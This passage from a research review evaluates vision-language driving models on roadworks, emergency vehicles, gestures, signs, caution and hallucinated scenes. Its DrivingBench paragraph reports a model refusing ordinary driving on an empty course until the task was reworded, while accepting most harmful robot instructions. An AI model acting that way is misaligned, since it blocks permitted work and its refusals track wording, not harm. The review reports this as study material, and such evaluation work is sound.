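*SteerVLA* includes a case study in which a construction site blocks the car's lane. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described the scene roughly correctly but struggled to say what the car should do next. SteerVLA's fine-tuned high-level model gave the instruction to drive around the site. This is a single example, and Flash-Lite is a small model that received only one front image, the car's recent motion and the command to follow the road.

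SteerVLA scores high on Bench2Drive's construction routes, which shows that a trained model can learn this manoeuvre in a simulator, although the scenario description does not mention a flagger. *nuReasoning* has far more work-zone material, but its main planning scores combine all scene types.

### Emergency vehicles and accident scenes

A parked ambulance requires little more than ordinary care, but one with its siren on may cross a red light, drive on the shoulder or pass between two queues of cars. The model has to detect that the ambulance is active, work out where it is heading, and determine whether the autonomous car is in its way.

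How other drivers react matters as much as the ambulance itself. They may brake, change lanes, or pull towards the edges of their lanes to open a corridor down the middle. A model that predicts they will keep driving normally will be wrong about the next few seconds, even if it has identified the ambulance.

#### Seeing the vehicle in time

An emergency vehicle often approaches from behind, out of view of the single front camera that SteerVLA and SimLingo use. On Bench2Drive's five routes with an emergency vehicle, SteerVLA scored 76 and SimLingo scored 70. These are among the lowest scores in SteerVLA's long-tail set, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance.

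According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), earlier models failed to yield to emergency vehicles because some lacked cameras all around the car and others had too little training data. The paper's own model, BevAD, did not yield when trained on a small dataset, but with more data it learned to merge into slower traffic so that the emergency vehicle could pass. This is good evidence that missing views and missing examples explain part of the problem. BevAD writes no reasoning, so the result also shows that a model can learn to yield on a highway without it.

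The systems in these tests also lack audio input. They use cameras and, in some cases, lidar or radar, so they can't detect a siren from behind a building.

#### Judging the risk

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs on 105 simulated videos of encounters between an emergency vehicle and other traffic. The models had to label each video as normal, a near miss or a collision. The published scores imply that 74 videos were normal, 25 were near misses and 6 were collisions.

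Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy, at 70.5%, because it labelled every video as normal. LLaVA-Llama3-8B labelled all but one video as a near miss and scored 22.9%. MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B was the only model to recognise any collisions. It found three of the six, but it also reported a collision in 45 videos that had none. No model recognised cases from all three classes.

These results are bad, but they don't measure yielding. The camera is on the emergency vehicle, so the models never have to decide how a civilian car should respond. In four of the seven types of encounter, the siren is off and other drivers follow the normal rules. The test also gives only a final label, which doesn't show whether a model missed a collision or saw it and misjudged it.

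Zhu and colleagues also tested software that predicts where vehicles will go in the next five seconds. The best trained predictor was off by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 1.44 metres for assuming that every vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. The predictors had learned from ordinary traffic, and each type of encounter had only one recorded episode, so the emergency vehicle may not fully explain the errors. Still, a planner that relied on these predictions would often use wrong future positions for the other cars.

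#### Choosing to yield

*HiDrive* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests driving decisions with a closed-loop benchmark of 330 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 30 driving abilities. In one scenario, an emergency vehicle comes up behind the car at a red light, and the car has to decide whether it can safely cross the line to make room. Other scenarios involve a crash ahead, a failed traffic light, or a police officer who orders the car to pull over.

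The score for each route is a product:

Score = R × L × E

R is the share of the route that the car completes. L and E both start at 1. L falls with collisions and traffic offences, and E falls when the car breaks a social rule. Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle multiplies E by 0.5, and ignoring a police order to stop sets L to 0. Running a red light normally multiplies L by 0.7, but there is no penalty when the car does it to let an emergency vehicle through. Under HiDrive's scoring, the car should therefore run the light if an ambulance needs to pass, although national law may not always allow this.

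All ten systems in the comparison were trained on Bench2Drive's training set, which has few such situations. The table shows five of the systems, with scores out of 100. HiDrive's "thorny" set contains the scenarios in which rules conflict, including the red-light scenario and accident scenes.

| System | Uses a language model | All routes | Thorny set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 21.9 | 22.3 |
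| DiffusionDrive | No | 34.2 | 38.1 |
| ORION | Yes | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| SimLingo | Yes | 42.3 | 43.8 |
| KnowVal | Yes | 46.6 | 47.9 |

KnowVal, which looks up traffic knowledge and uses it to choose between trajectories, came first on HiDrive. KnowVal and HiDrive share authors, so an independent test would be useful. The systems with language models did better than those without, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

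It is hard to tell from these totals whether a system yields to emergency vehicles. A car that blocks the ambulance but otherwise finishes its route perfectly scores 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 50 out of 100, which is higher than KnowVal's average. Most systems also score higher on the difficult set than on basic driving. Xia and colleagues explain that basic tasks more often end in a crash or a standstill, while a car can ignore a social rule and continue. HiDrive includes emergency scenarios, but they do not report separate scores for them, which would be the most useful results.

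#### Passing an accident

At an accident scene, the model has to recognise that the stopped vehicles will not move, find out whether the road is closed, and watch for people on foot. Bench2Drive's ten accident routes, much like the construction routes, require the car to get around the obstruction while dealing with other traffic. SteerVLA scored 86.33 on the accident routes, and SimLingo scored 68.91.

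*SteerVLA* also describes two simulated runs, on other routes, in which SimLingo crashed. In one, a car in the next lane did not make room for a lane change, and SimLingo reacted too late and hit another vehicle. In the other, it correctly decided to slow down behind a vehicle blocking the lane but braked too late, a clear failure of manoeuvre. Neither run tests whether a model understands that firefighters have closed a street, a situation that has caused trouble for robotaxis on real roads.

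### Hand signals

A hand signal can override any traffic light or sign, but only if the person giving it has the authority to direct traffic. The model has to work out who is signalling, whether they have that authority, what the signal means and which driver it is for. For example, an officer may hold up one palm to stop the car while waving cross traffic through with the other hand. The car must keep waiting even after the officer lowers the palm.

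Pedestrians also gesture, but they have no authority to direct traffic. If a pedestrian waves the car on, they are giving up their turn, and the car still has to check that the road is clear. *Gesture Matters* (2026) cites a study from Qatar in which drivers yielded 2.8 times as often when pedestrians gestured to them. However, *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites an estimate that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings.

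#### A direct test of language models

Bossen and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether VLMs can read traffic gestures. One actor stood in front of a white wall, one to two metres from the camera, and performed eight signals, including "stop", "go", "reverse", "follow" and hailing a taxi. The researchers cut the videos into eight-frame segments of about a quarter of a second and asked three models to choose among nine labels. As a baseline, they classified captions written by human drivers in the same way.

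The table shows accuracy and the F1 score, which combines how many gestures a model finds with how often its answers are right. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | F1 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.72 | 0.70 | Similar gestures, such as "forward" and "follow", are hard to tell apart |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | Takes "reverse" for "stop" and "left" for "forward" |
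| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Answers "stop" for 56 of 62 segments |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Answers "hail" for 53 of 62 segments |

Qwen2 almost always answered "stop", so its accuracy mostly reflects how often that was correct. At the roadworks, it would leave the car standing at the cones however clearly the worker waved. VideoLLaMA2 would usually mistake the worker for someone hailing a taxi. Both errors are missed cues, since the models detected a person but did not identify what the movement meant.

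Part of the difficulty comes from the test itself, since the human score was only 0.70. A quarter of a second is too short to show many gestures, and one human captioner also mistook a segment of "reverse" for a signal to stop or slow down. But in the published example, the models did no better with the whole "reverse" clip. VideoLLaMA2 still answered "stop", and Qwen2 suggested the person might be saying hello or goodbye.

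The test used only about 16 seconds of video and models that could run on a single graphics card in early 2025. Current models may do much better, but a real worker would be further away, perhaps in rain or beside other people, and the test did not include a traffic light that contradicted the gesture. The researchers also filmed 18 videos of police directing real traffic during a bicycle race, but published them without labels and did not test the models on them.

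#### Specialised recognisers

Networks built only for gestures do better under controlled conditions. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes one that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, during which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels about five metres. It could recognise only a limited set of standard gestures, so the result may not extend to a roadworker who improvises. The same source cites a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some commercial robotaxis now respond to traffic police.

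Recognising gestures live is harder than classifying finished clips. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), which presents a recogniser for Chinese police gestures, explains that a live system can use only past frames and has to avoid changing its answer while the officer's arms move between positions. Missing a "stop" can also be much worse than stopping unnecessarily, so the paper favours letting the recogniser withhold an answer when it is unsure. A driving model could then wait for the officer to repeat the signal.

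Lack of data limits both kinds of system. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists only one public dataset of police gestures. It has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese signals. Bossen and colleagues mention another dataset, with 250 sequences, but it contains only the positions of body joints. A VLM needs images, so it cannot be tested on that dataset in the usual way.

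Tests of gesture recognition also do not assess the driving decision that follows. A recogniser can correctly output "go" without identifying whether the person is a police officer or a passer-by, or whether the signal was meant for the next lane. WOD-E2E's construction scenes may include such cases, but its overall score does not isolate them.

### Unclear and contradictory signs

Current models recognise stop signs easily, but signs are harder to interpret when they apply only to some lanes, vehicles or times of day, or when they consist mostly of text. A truck may also hide half of a sign, or the car may pass a sign long before its rule matters, so the model has to retain the rule until then.

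#### Reading signs and linking them to lanes

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues) tested general and driving-specific VLMs on VLADBench, a set of 12,000 questions about 2,000 still scenes and 3,000 videos. Some questions ask what a sign or marking means, while others ask which lane a sign or light applies to, how two signs relate, or who has the right of way. Each multiple-choice question has 4 to 10 similar options, so a vague idea of the scene is not enough to pick the right one.

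Of the models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, only Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored above 60 out of 100 overall. The weak areas included reading traffic signals, matching signs to lanes, judging other road users' intentions and choosing a manoeuvre. Errors with signals could involve missed cues, and matching a sign to the wrong lane leads the car to apply a rule that isn't meant for it.

In one task, a model is shown a video in which a sign or marking is visible early on but partly covered by the end, and must state its meaning. Scores ranged from 28 to 72 in the 2025 preprint of *Fine-Grained Evaluation*. For choosing a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or borrowing the next lane, they ranged from 14 to 58. The questions differ in difficulty, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but they show that models had trouble with decisions as well as with reading signs and markings.

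Li and colleagues found that improving the part of the model that processes images may help more than enlarging the language model. This suggests that missed visual cues are a large part of the problem. However, VLADBench's prompts told the models that no explanation was needed, so it does not measure what they could do if they reasoned in words first. It also predates the strongest current models.

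#### Temporary and text-heavy signs

*DriveQA* (2025) tests knowledge of signs and right-of-way rules, much like a written driving test. Temporary traffic control signs were among the easiest after fine-tuning, probably because they are large and have a distinctive orange background. But accuracy on them did not consistently exceed 90%, and an error rate of around one in ten would be high for a sign that closes a lane.

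Models read work-zone signs poorly in *ROADWork*, but the *DriveQA* models had been fine-tuned on signs and could choose from a set of answers. In a real work zone, the model has to find the sign, read it from a distance and decide whether it matters.

Larger models also have difficulty with complex signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-78B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to understand signs with several symbols, complicated layouts or text in more than one language. A model can recognise most of a sign and still get the rule wrong, for example by reading "no entry" but missing an exception for buses. The paper proposes training a VLM to divide each sign into functional parts and then reason about how the parts combine.

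#### Obeying a sign after reading it

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner obeys traffic signs, separately from whether it can read them. Its simulator has no camera images, so a planner cannot misread a sign. The benchmark covers 34 signs in 29 types of scenario, with 5,800 test scenes. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. In some scenes, disobeying the sign has an advantage, for example when a forbidden street is shorter than the legal route.

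Standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the scenes, but nobody had given them the rules for the signs. One of them, PlanT-2, passed 5.9%. Smirnova and colleagues then gave it the identity of each sign and a memory for the sign currently in force, and trained it on examples of legal driving, after which it passed 72.3%.

The remaining 27.7% is the more useful figure because the planner had information about which signs were present, so these failures can't be missed cues. It must have learned the wrong rule or failed to carry out the manoeuvre, for example by getting stuck before a turn. None of the 17 planners was a VLM, and the benchmark leaves out signs that depend on the time or type of vehicle. Running a reasoning model on the same scenes, with the signs described in text, would be a good test of whether language helps with rules.

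Situations where cues contradict each other are the least tested. In one simulated run, BevAD waited at a crossing until the pedestrians had gone and then drove through a red light. It had apparently learned to use the empty crossing, rather than the light, as its cue to go. Red-light offences occurred in 19% of its unsuccessful runs. The tests of sign understanding above mostly cover valid signs, so they reveal little about what a VLM would do if a temporary sign pointed left while the painted arrow pointed right.

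### Which failure dominates

The table lists the failure that the evidence best supports for each type of scene. Only the results for construction, hand signals and complex signs come directly from tests of VLMs, and most of those tests were not designed to separate the three failures.

| Scene type | Failure that seems to dominate | Basis for this judgement | No good public test of |
|---|---|---|---|
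| Construction zones | Wrong rule: the model detects the cones but reasons from the old markings | Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis, and one example in *SteerVLA* | Flaggers, pilot cars and traffic taking turns in one lane |
| Approaching emergency vehicles | Missed cue, at least in models with only a front camera | Low scores on five simulated routes, and BevAD's improvement with more data | Yielding by a VLM that can see all around the car, scored separately |
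| Accident scenes | Unclear; late or badly timed manoeuvres are one known problem | Ten simulated routes | Streets closed by police or firefighters |
| Hand signals | Missed cue: the model sees the person but misreads the gesture | Eight acted clips and three older models | Current models on real roads, especially when a gesture contradicts a light |
| Complex or hidden signs | Missed cue, often followed by applying a sign to the wrong lane | VLADBench and *SignReasoner* | Whether a VLM that has read the sign correctly then obeys it |
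| Contradictory signs, markings and lights | Unknown | No direct results for VLMs | The conflict itself, with a score for which instruction the model follows |

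## How much caution the models choose

A model can read a scene correctly and still drive too fast for it, or stop when it should go. The Convention on Road Traffic forbids both mistakes. Appropriate caution means a speed, gap or stop that keeps the risk low without creating a new hazard or blocking the road.

### A speed limit from the visible distance

The convention's duty to be able to stop within the visible distance can be written as a formula. Suppose a car travels at speed v, needs t seconds to react, and then loses b metres per second of speed every second. It can stop in time if

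vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d

where d is the length of road ahead that is visibly clear. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The highest speed that meets the condition is

v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd)

With 20 metres of clear view, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it sees is about 10.8 metres per second, or 39 km/h. The car travels 5.4 metres before it starts to brake and 14.6 metres while braking. The limit drops to 29 km/h if the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, or if a slippery road halves the braking rate.

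The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. At the roadworks, the car has to use the oncoming lane, where another car may be approaching. Each car then has only half of the 20 metres to stop in, which lowers the limit to about 26 km/h. The right speed therefore depends both on how far the cameras reach and on what might come into view, which a model that reasons about the scene could help predict.

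A car that creeps past the cones at 3 km/h also satisfies the formula, so excessive caution needs a separate test. One option is to remove the hazard from a scene and check whether the car still brakes.

A reasoning trace that only advises care cannot be checked against such a limit. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) gives a typical example, a question about what a car should do on a wintry road. One model's answer lists driving slowly, using low beams and signalling. The reference answer is no more specific and only recommends extra attention because of ice. "Slowly" could mean 50 km/h or 15 km/h, and the model would have to estimate how much the ice lengthens the braking distance to choose between them.

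Models are worse at estimating risk than at naming the hazard. In *Safety4DM* (2026), fine-tuned VLMs recognised floodwater in more than 99% of cases but got both the road condition and its level of risk right in fewer than 79%.

### From general rules to one scene

Traffic laws and driver handbooks give more specific guidance than an instruction to be careful, and several systems look it up during the drive. In *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the camera images and writes a search query. The system uses the query to retrieve the five closest sentences from Boston's traffic regulations, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten informal norms. GPT-4o then separates mandatory rules from safety advice and judges each available action, such as keeping the same speed or slowing down. The system keeps only the actions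 judged both legal and safe.

Retrieval can remove needless caution. Without the retrieved text, GPT-4o judged it illegal and unsafe to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. It accepted the manoeuvre when given the passage from the manual that permits it. At a T-junction without signs, however, the manual advises drivers with right of way to make sure the other driver is yielding. Given this advice, GPT-4o called driving on at constant speed illegal, apparently treating the advice as law.

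Both cases come from a set of 30 situations that the researchers described in text. The available actions also don't specify speeds, so the system can decide that the car should slow down at the roadworks but not by how much.

LLaDA uses a similar idea to adapt a car to a new region. According to *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a language model interprets the local driver handbook and adjusts the car's driving to match, without further training. For example, the car could drop a plan to turn on a red light when it enters a city that doesn't allow it.

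#### Finding the rules that apply

A search by similarity can return the wrong rule. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, point out that a search for "work zone" may bring up general speed limits and miss the lower limit for work zones. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and tagged each one with the conditions under which it applies, using a scheme of 227 tags. If K is the set of tags on a provision and Q is the set of tags that describe the scene, the system retrieves the provision only if

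K ⊆ Q

A provision tagged "urban road" and "work zone" applies only when the scene has both tags. A language model then turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

Jian and colleagues scored these lists by how many words they shared with lists written by people, with 1 as a perfect score. Their method scored 0.733 for required behaviour and 0.772 for forbidden behaviour, while the best of the other methods scored 0.364 and 0.390. The improvement is large, but word overlap is a poor measure of numerical limits, because a limit of 50 km/h differs from a limit of 30 km/h by only one word. The system also received the scene tags as input, so the test did not cover recognising a work zone from images.

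Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, draw a related distinction between relevant rules and rules that apply. A rule about pedestrians hidden by parked vans is relevant wherever a van is parked, but it applies only if someone could step out into the car's path. The researchers wrote their risk rules in a formal language. A program checks each rule's conditions against the detected objects, their positions and their speeds, and reports that one object endangers another only if all the conditions hold. The VLM receives these results in plain words.

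On scenes from *nuReasoning*, this method raised the planning score by 1.30 points and the collision score by 2.76 points compared with retrieving rules by similarity. Retrieving more rules did not work as well, because it added more rules that did not apply. The gains are modest and come from an open-loop test on 387 scenes. Like the language-model monitor described earlier, the method depends on what the detectors find.

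### Rating the alternatives

A model can also learn caution from examples of what the driver could have done instead. *nuReasoning* labels these counterfactual actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. A safe action raises no concern about safety or traffic rules. A suboptimal one needlessly gives up safety margin, comfort, efficiency or progress, and an unsafe one risks a specific collision, a traffic violation or leaving the road. At the roadworks, following the car ahead at walking pace would probably be safe, waiting at the cones indefinitely would be suboptimal, and pulling out in front of an oncoming car would be unsafe.

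The benchmark asks models to rate such actions and to pick out the unsafe ones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on *nuReasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | not fine-tuned |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | not fine-tuned |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 83.4% |

Without specific training, none of these models judged the alternatives well. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, although it had drafted the labels and experts had agreed with 76% of its drafts before making corrections. That figure is not directly comparable with its test result, because Gemini also had access to measured object positions and the car's recorded path when it drafted the labels, and experts may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

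Fine-tuning nearly doubled the scores of the Qwen models. Part of the gain may come from learning where the annotators drew the line between suboptimal and unsafe. *nuReasoning* acknowledges that this line depends partly on driving policy. The scores do not show whether a model tends to be too cautious or not cautious enough. Following too closely and stopping for no reason can both be suboptimal, so a model that confused the two could still give the right label.

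The same benchmark asks for some of the quantities that a safe speed depends on. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Question | Margin allowed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky is this action? | None | 44.7% | 86.5% |
| Which action is unsafe? | None | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| How far away is the object? | 1 m plus 5% | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| How fast is the object moving? | 1 m/s plus 5% | 14.5% | 31.5% |
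| How long until the paths conflict? | 0.5 s plus 5% | 7.1% | 16.2% |

After training, the model usually gave the right risk label but rarely estimated the time to a conflict correctly. It can therefore learn that pulling out is unsafe in scenes like those it was trained on, but it could not reliably judge whether a gap in oncoming traffic was long enough.

#### Comparisons with human judgement

*Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* compared an early VLM's risk ratings of traffic images with people's ratings. It suggests that giving the model right-of-way rules or the speeds of other vehicles might bring its ratings closer to people's. A still image leaves out much of what makes a scene dangerous, including how fast everything is moving.

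*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave VLMs five dashcam frames covering two seconds and asked how fast the car should drive next. The choices were "stop", "slow" (about 2 to 18 km/h) and "moderate" (anything faster). The answers improved substantially when the prompt included the car's current speed, which any car can supply. But these choices are too broad to test stopping distance, because the two limits calculated above, 26 and 39 km/h, are both "moderate".

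In *INSIGHT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to point to the part of an image most likely to become dangerous. One annotator marked a single hazard in each of 1,000 images after looking at it for at most five seconds, and two others reviewed 100 of them. These labels can teach a model where an experienced driver would look, but they may also pass on the main annotator's habits, and they do not indicate how much to slow down.

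Scoring rules can also favour caution. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) has a useful score that penalises invented hazards, but its score for the recommended action weights safety at 2, whether the car can carry out the advice at 2, and efficiency at 1. Advice to stop for no reason could therefore lose as little as a fifth of the marks.

### Too little and too much caution in driving tests

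General-purpose models sometimes choose caution without a clear reason. In examples from *DriveAction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to choose braking or slowing down even when it could not identify the most dangerous road user. This is reasonable if something dangerous is nearby, but it would also stop a car in harmless scenes.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla and asked them to drive through a course of cones. During development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive, even though the car park was empty. After the researchers reworded the task and changed the tools, it drove on every attempt and was the only one of four models to finish the course. They also cite a test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. Astra's caution evidently depended more on how people presented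 the task than on the danger.

#### The same street with and without a pedestrian

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with pairs of simulated scenes, which were reconstructions of real streets with a parked vehicle added. In only one scene of each pair, a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked vehicle, 1.1 to 2 seconds ahead of the car. A good driver slows a little before the parked vehicle in both scenes, brakes hard only if someone appears, and drives on once the way is clear.

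They tested two VLAs (AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and LAW, a planner without a language model. They first trained each model on recorded views of such scenes, then trained it further in closed loop. The table shows closed-loop results for 163 pairs.

| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
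| AutoVLA | Open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% | 97.8% |
| AutoVLA | Open- and closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% | 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| ReCogDrive | Open- and closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| LAW | Original | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| LAW | Open-loop | 0% | 22.7% | 98.5% |
| LAW | Open- and closed-loop | 1.8% | 42.3% | 96.2% |

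The original LAW never hit anyone because it hardly moved. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked it first. The original VLAs hit the pedestrian in more than a third of runs. After the first stage of training, AutoVLA did better in open-loop tests, but its closed-loop collision rate doubled. Closed-loop training corrected this and made both VLAs safer without slowing their progress much on the empty street.

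The paired scenes were also important for training. When Luo and colleagues left the scenes without pedestrians out of ReCogDrive's open-loop training, its share of collision-free plans rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress on empty streets fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, because it had learned to slow down everywhere. Measured unnecessary braking rose only from 0.3% to 5%, so a test for hard braking can miss a car that drives too slowly.

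AutoVLA and ReCogDrive were not cautious enough at stop signs before they were trained on junctions with them. AutoVLA stopped properly before the line in 10% of open-loop tests, and ReCogDrive in none. Training raised these figures to 89.7% for AutoVLA and 66.7% for ReCogDrive. Where the sign applied to another road, AutoVLA braked needlessly in 3.6% of cases and ReCogDrive in none.

Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the version with open-loop training in four, and the version with both open-loop and closed-loop training in two. Five trials are too few to rank the versions. When the dummy appeared, the original model was typically driving at 3.98 metres per second and was 1.9 seconds, or about 7.6 metres, from the crossing point. With the reaction time and braking rate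 used above, it could have stopped in 4 metres, but it slowed by only about 1 metre per second.

The car was therefore slow enough to stop but did not brake hard enough. The open-loop version did better mainly because it approached at 2.87 metres per second and had more time. None of the versions stopped completely. In simulation too, the VLAs learned to slow down before a possible hazard much better than they learned to brake for a real one.

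Other driving systems also fail to give way. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 of them at a Chinese competition held on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally.

### Reasoning or fixed limits

Researchers disagree about whether a model that knows the general rules can set its own limits. Jian et al. and Cai et al. favour language models partly because hand-written rules are hard to adapt when the law or the region changes. Rules also have exceptions, as at the roadworks. Jian et al. want future systems to allow justified deviations from the rules in safety-critical situations.

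The case for limits outside the model is that its output is never certain. *VLSA* (2025), a paper on robots in general, argues that safety training alone leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on probabilities, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary. *Vision and Language* (2026) offers some support from driving, since its clearest safety gains came when a planner had to respect constraints that people wrote in ordinary language. Feeding general image embeddings to a planner made its trajectories worse.

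The evidence on models' numerical accuracy favours setting speed limits outside the model. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B usually misjudged speeds and times to conflict, while a short program can apply the stopping formula to measured distances without error. In DrivingBench, the software rejected any command above 3.5 metres per second, regardless of the model's reasoning.

A formula cannot determine which unseen dangers a car should allow for. If a car always had to be able to stop for someone who might step out five metres ahead, it could pass parked cars at only about 17 km/h. Human drivers take that precaution near a school or after a ball rolls into the road, but not on every street. Choosing when to take it requires the kind of general knowledge that language models have.

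Combining the two approaches therefore seems more promising than using either alone. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a combination for robot navigation in which a language model turns an instruction into an explicit constraint and a separate filter enforces it. At the roadworks, the model could respond to the worker's signal by suspending the rule against crossing the line, and could identify the oncoming lane as the place where a car might appear. A separate program would then calculate the maximum speed, which the model could lower but not raise. The program would still depend on perception, so a falsely detected obstacle could stop the car. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this arrangement in driving, but they use formal rules only to inform the VLM about risks, not to limit the car's speed.

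## Hallucinated and misread scenes

Speed limits and traffic rules only help if the car interprets the scene correctly. A language model can plausibly describe a pedestrian who does not exist, and the car may then brake unnecessarily.

When a car approaches roadworks where a worker is waving, the model's reasoning trace might include a second worker who isn't there, or omit the real one. It might get an attribute wrong, such as the colour of the light or the distance to the cones. It might also describe the oncoming lane as clear and then recommend waiting for traffic in it, which is a contradiction. Invented objects mostly cause needless braking, missed objects can cause collisions, and wrong attributes can cause either.

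*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) measures invention with a ratio for each image:

ratio = H / |G ∪ L|

G is the set of objects in the scene, L is the set the model lists, and H is the number of objects it invented. Suppose the scene contains a worker, cones, a car and a traffic light, and the model lists the worker, the cones, the traffic light and a dog. G and L together contain five distinct objects, and only the dog is invented, so the ratio of H to that total is 0.2. The ratio would be the same if the model had also listed the car, so omissions need a separate measure.

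### Why models fill gaps

A VLM generates each word of its description based on both the image and the text so far. When the image is unclear, the model relies more on which words usually come next.

Suppose four out of five traces for similar streets mention a car ahead, so the odds of a car are 4 to 1 before the model uses the image. A clear image of an empty lane might be 100 times as likely if there is no car, which brings the odds down to 1 to 25. In fog, the image might be only twice as likely if there is no car, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of a car. Training pushes a VLM's probabilities in the same direction, though the model does not do this calculation explicitly. It then usually writes the likelier sentence, so in fog it would report a car, and the wording would not show that the odds were only 2 to 1.

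Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, suggest a similar explanation for errors in Alpamayo 1. They added noise, fog or lighting changes to images from 1,996 recorded drives. In one case, the model had advised keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead when given the original images. With degraded images, it wrote that nothing needed attention and the car should stay in its lane. Habit can therefore make a model miss a real car as well as invent one. The model also stated just as firmly that the lane was clear when the images were degraded.

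### Driving answers without an image

Taking the image away can show how much a model relies on habit. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 VLMs on clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as snow, motion blur or a failed camera), and completely black images. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers out of 100.

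The grader rated GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do almost as highly when the images were black (73.2) as when they were clean (75.8) or degraded (75.4). Multiple-choice accuracy is a stricter test because a fluent explanation earns no credit. The table shows results for three-option questions about how an object is moving, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
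|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models did about as well with a black image as with the real one. The other three did much worse with the black image, but this may not be a fault, since declining to answer is the right response in that case and the scoring counts it as an error.

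The models could guess partly because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the image. Habits from training also help them guess when one answer is usually right. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues used as the source of DriveBench's questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour. They balanced the answers for DriveBench, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every kind of degradation.

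With clean images, people correctly answered 93.3% of the questions about moving objects. When the images got worse, their score on questions about the car's own behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. The models therefore appear robust partly because they made little use of even the clean images.

Most models answered more cautiously when the question mentioned that the image was degraded. Their accuracy fell, and some replied that they could not judge from the image. When the question didn't mention the degradation, the models rarely did either.

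#### Newer models

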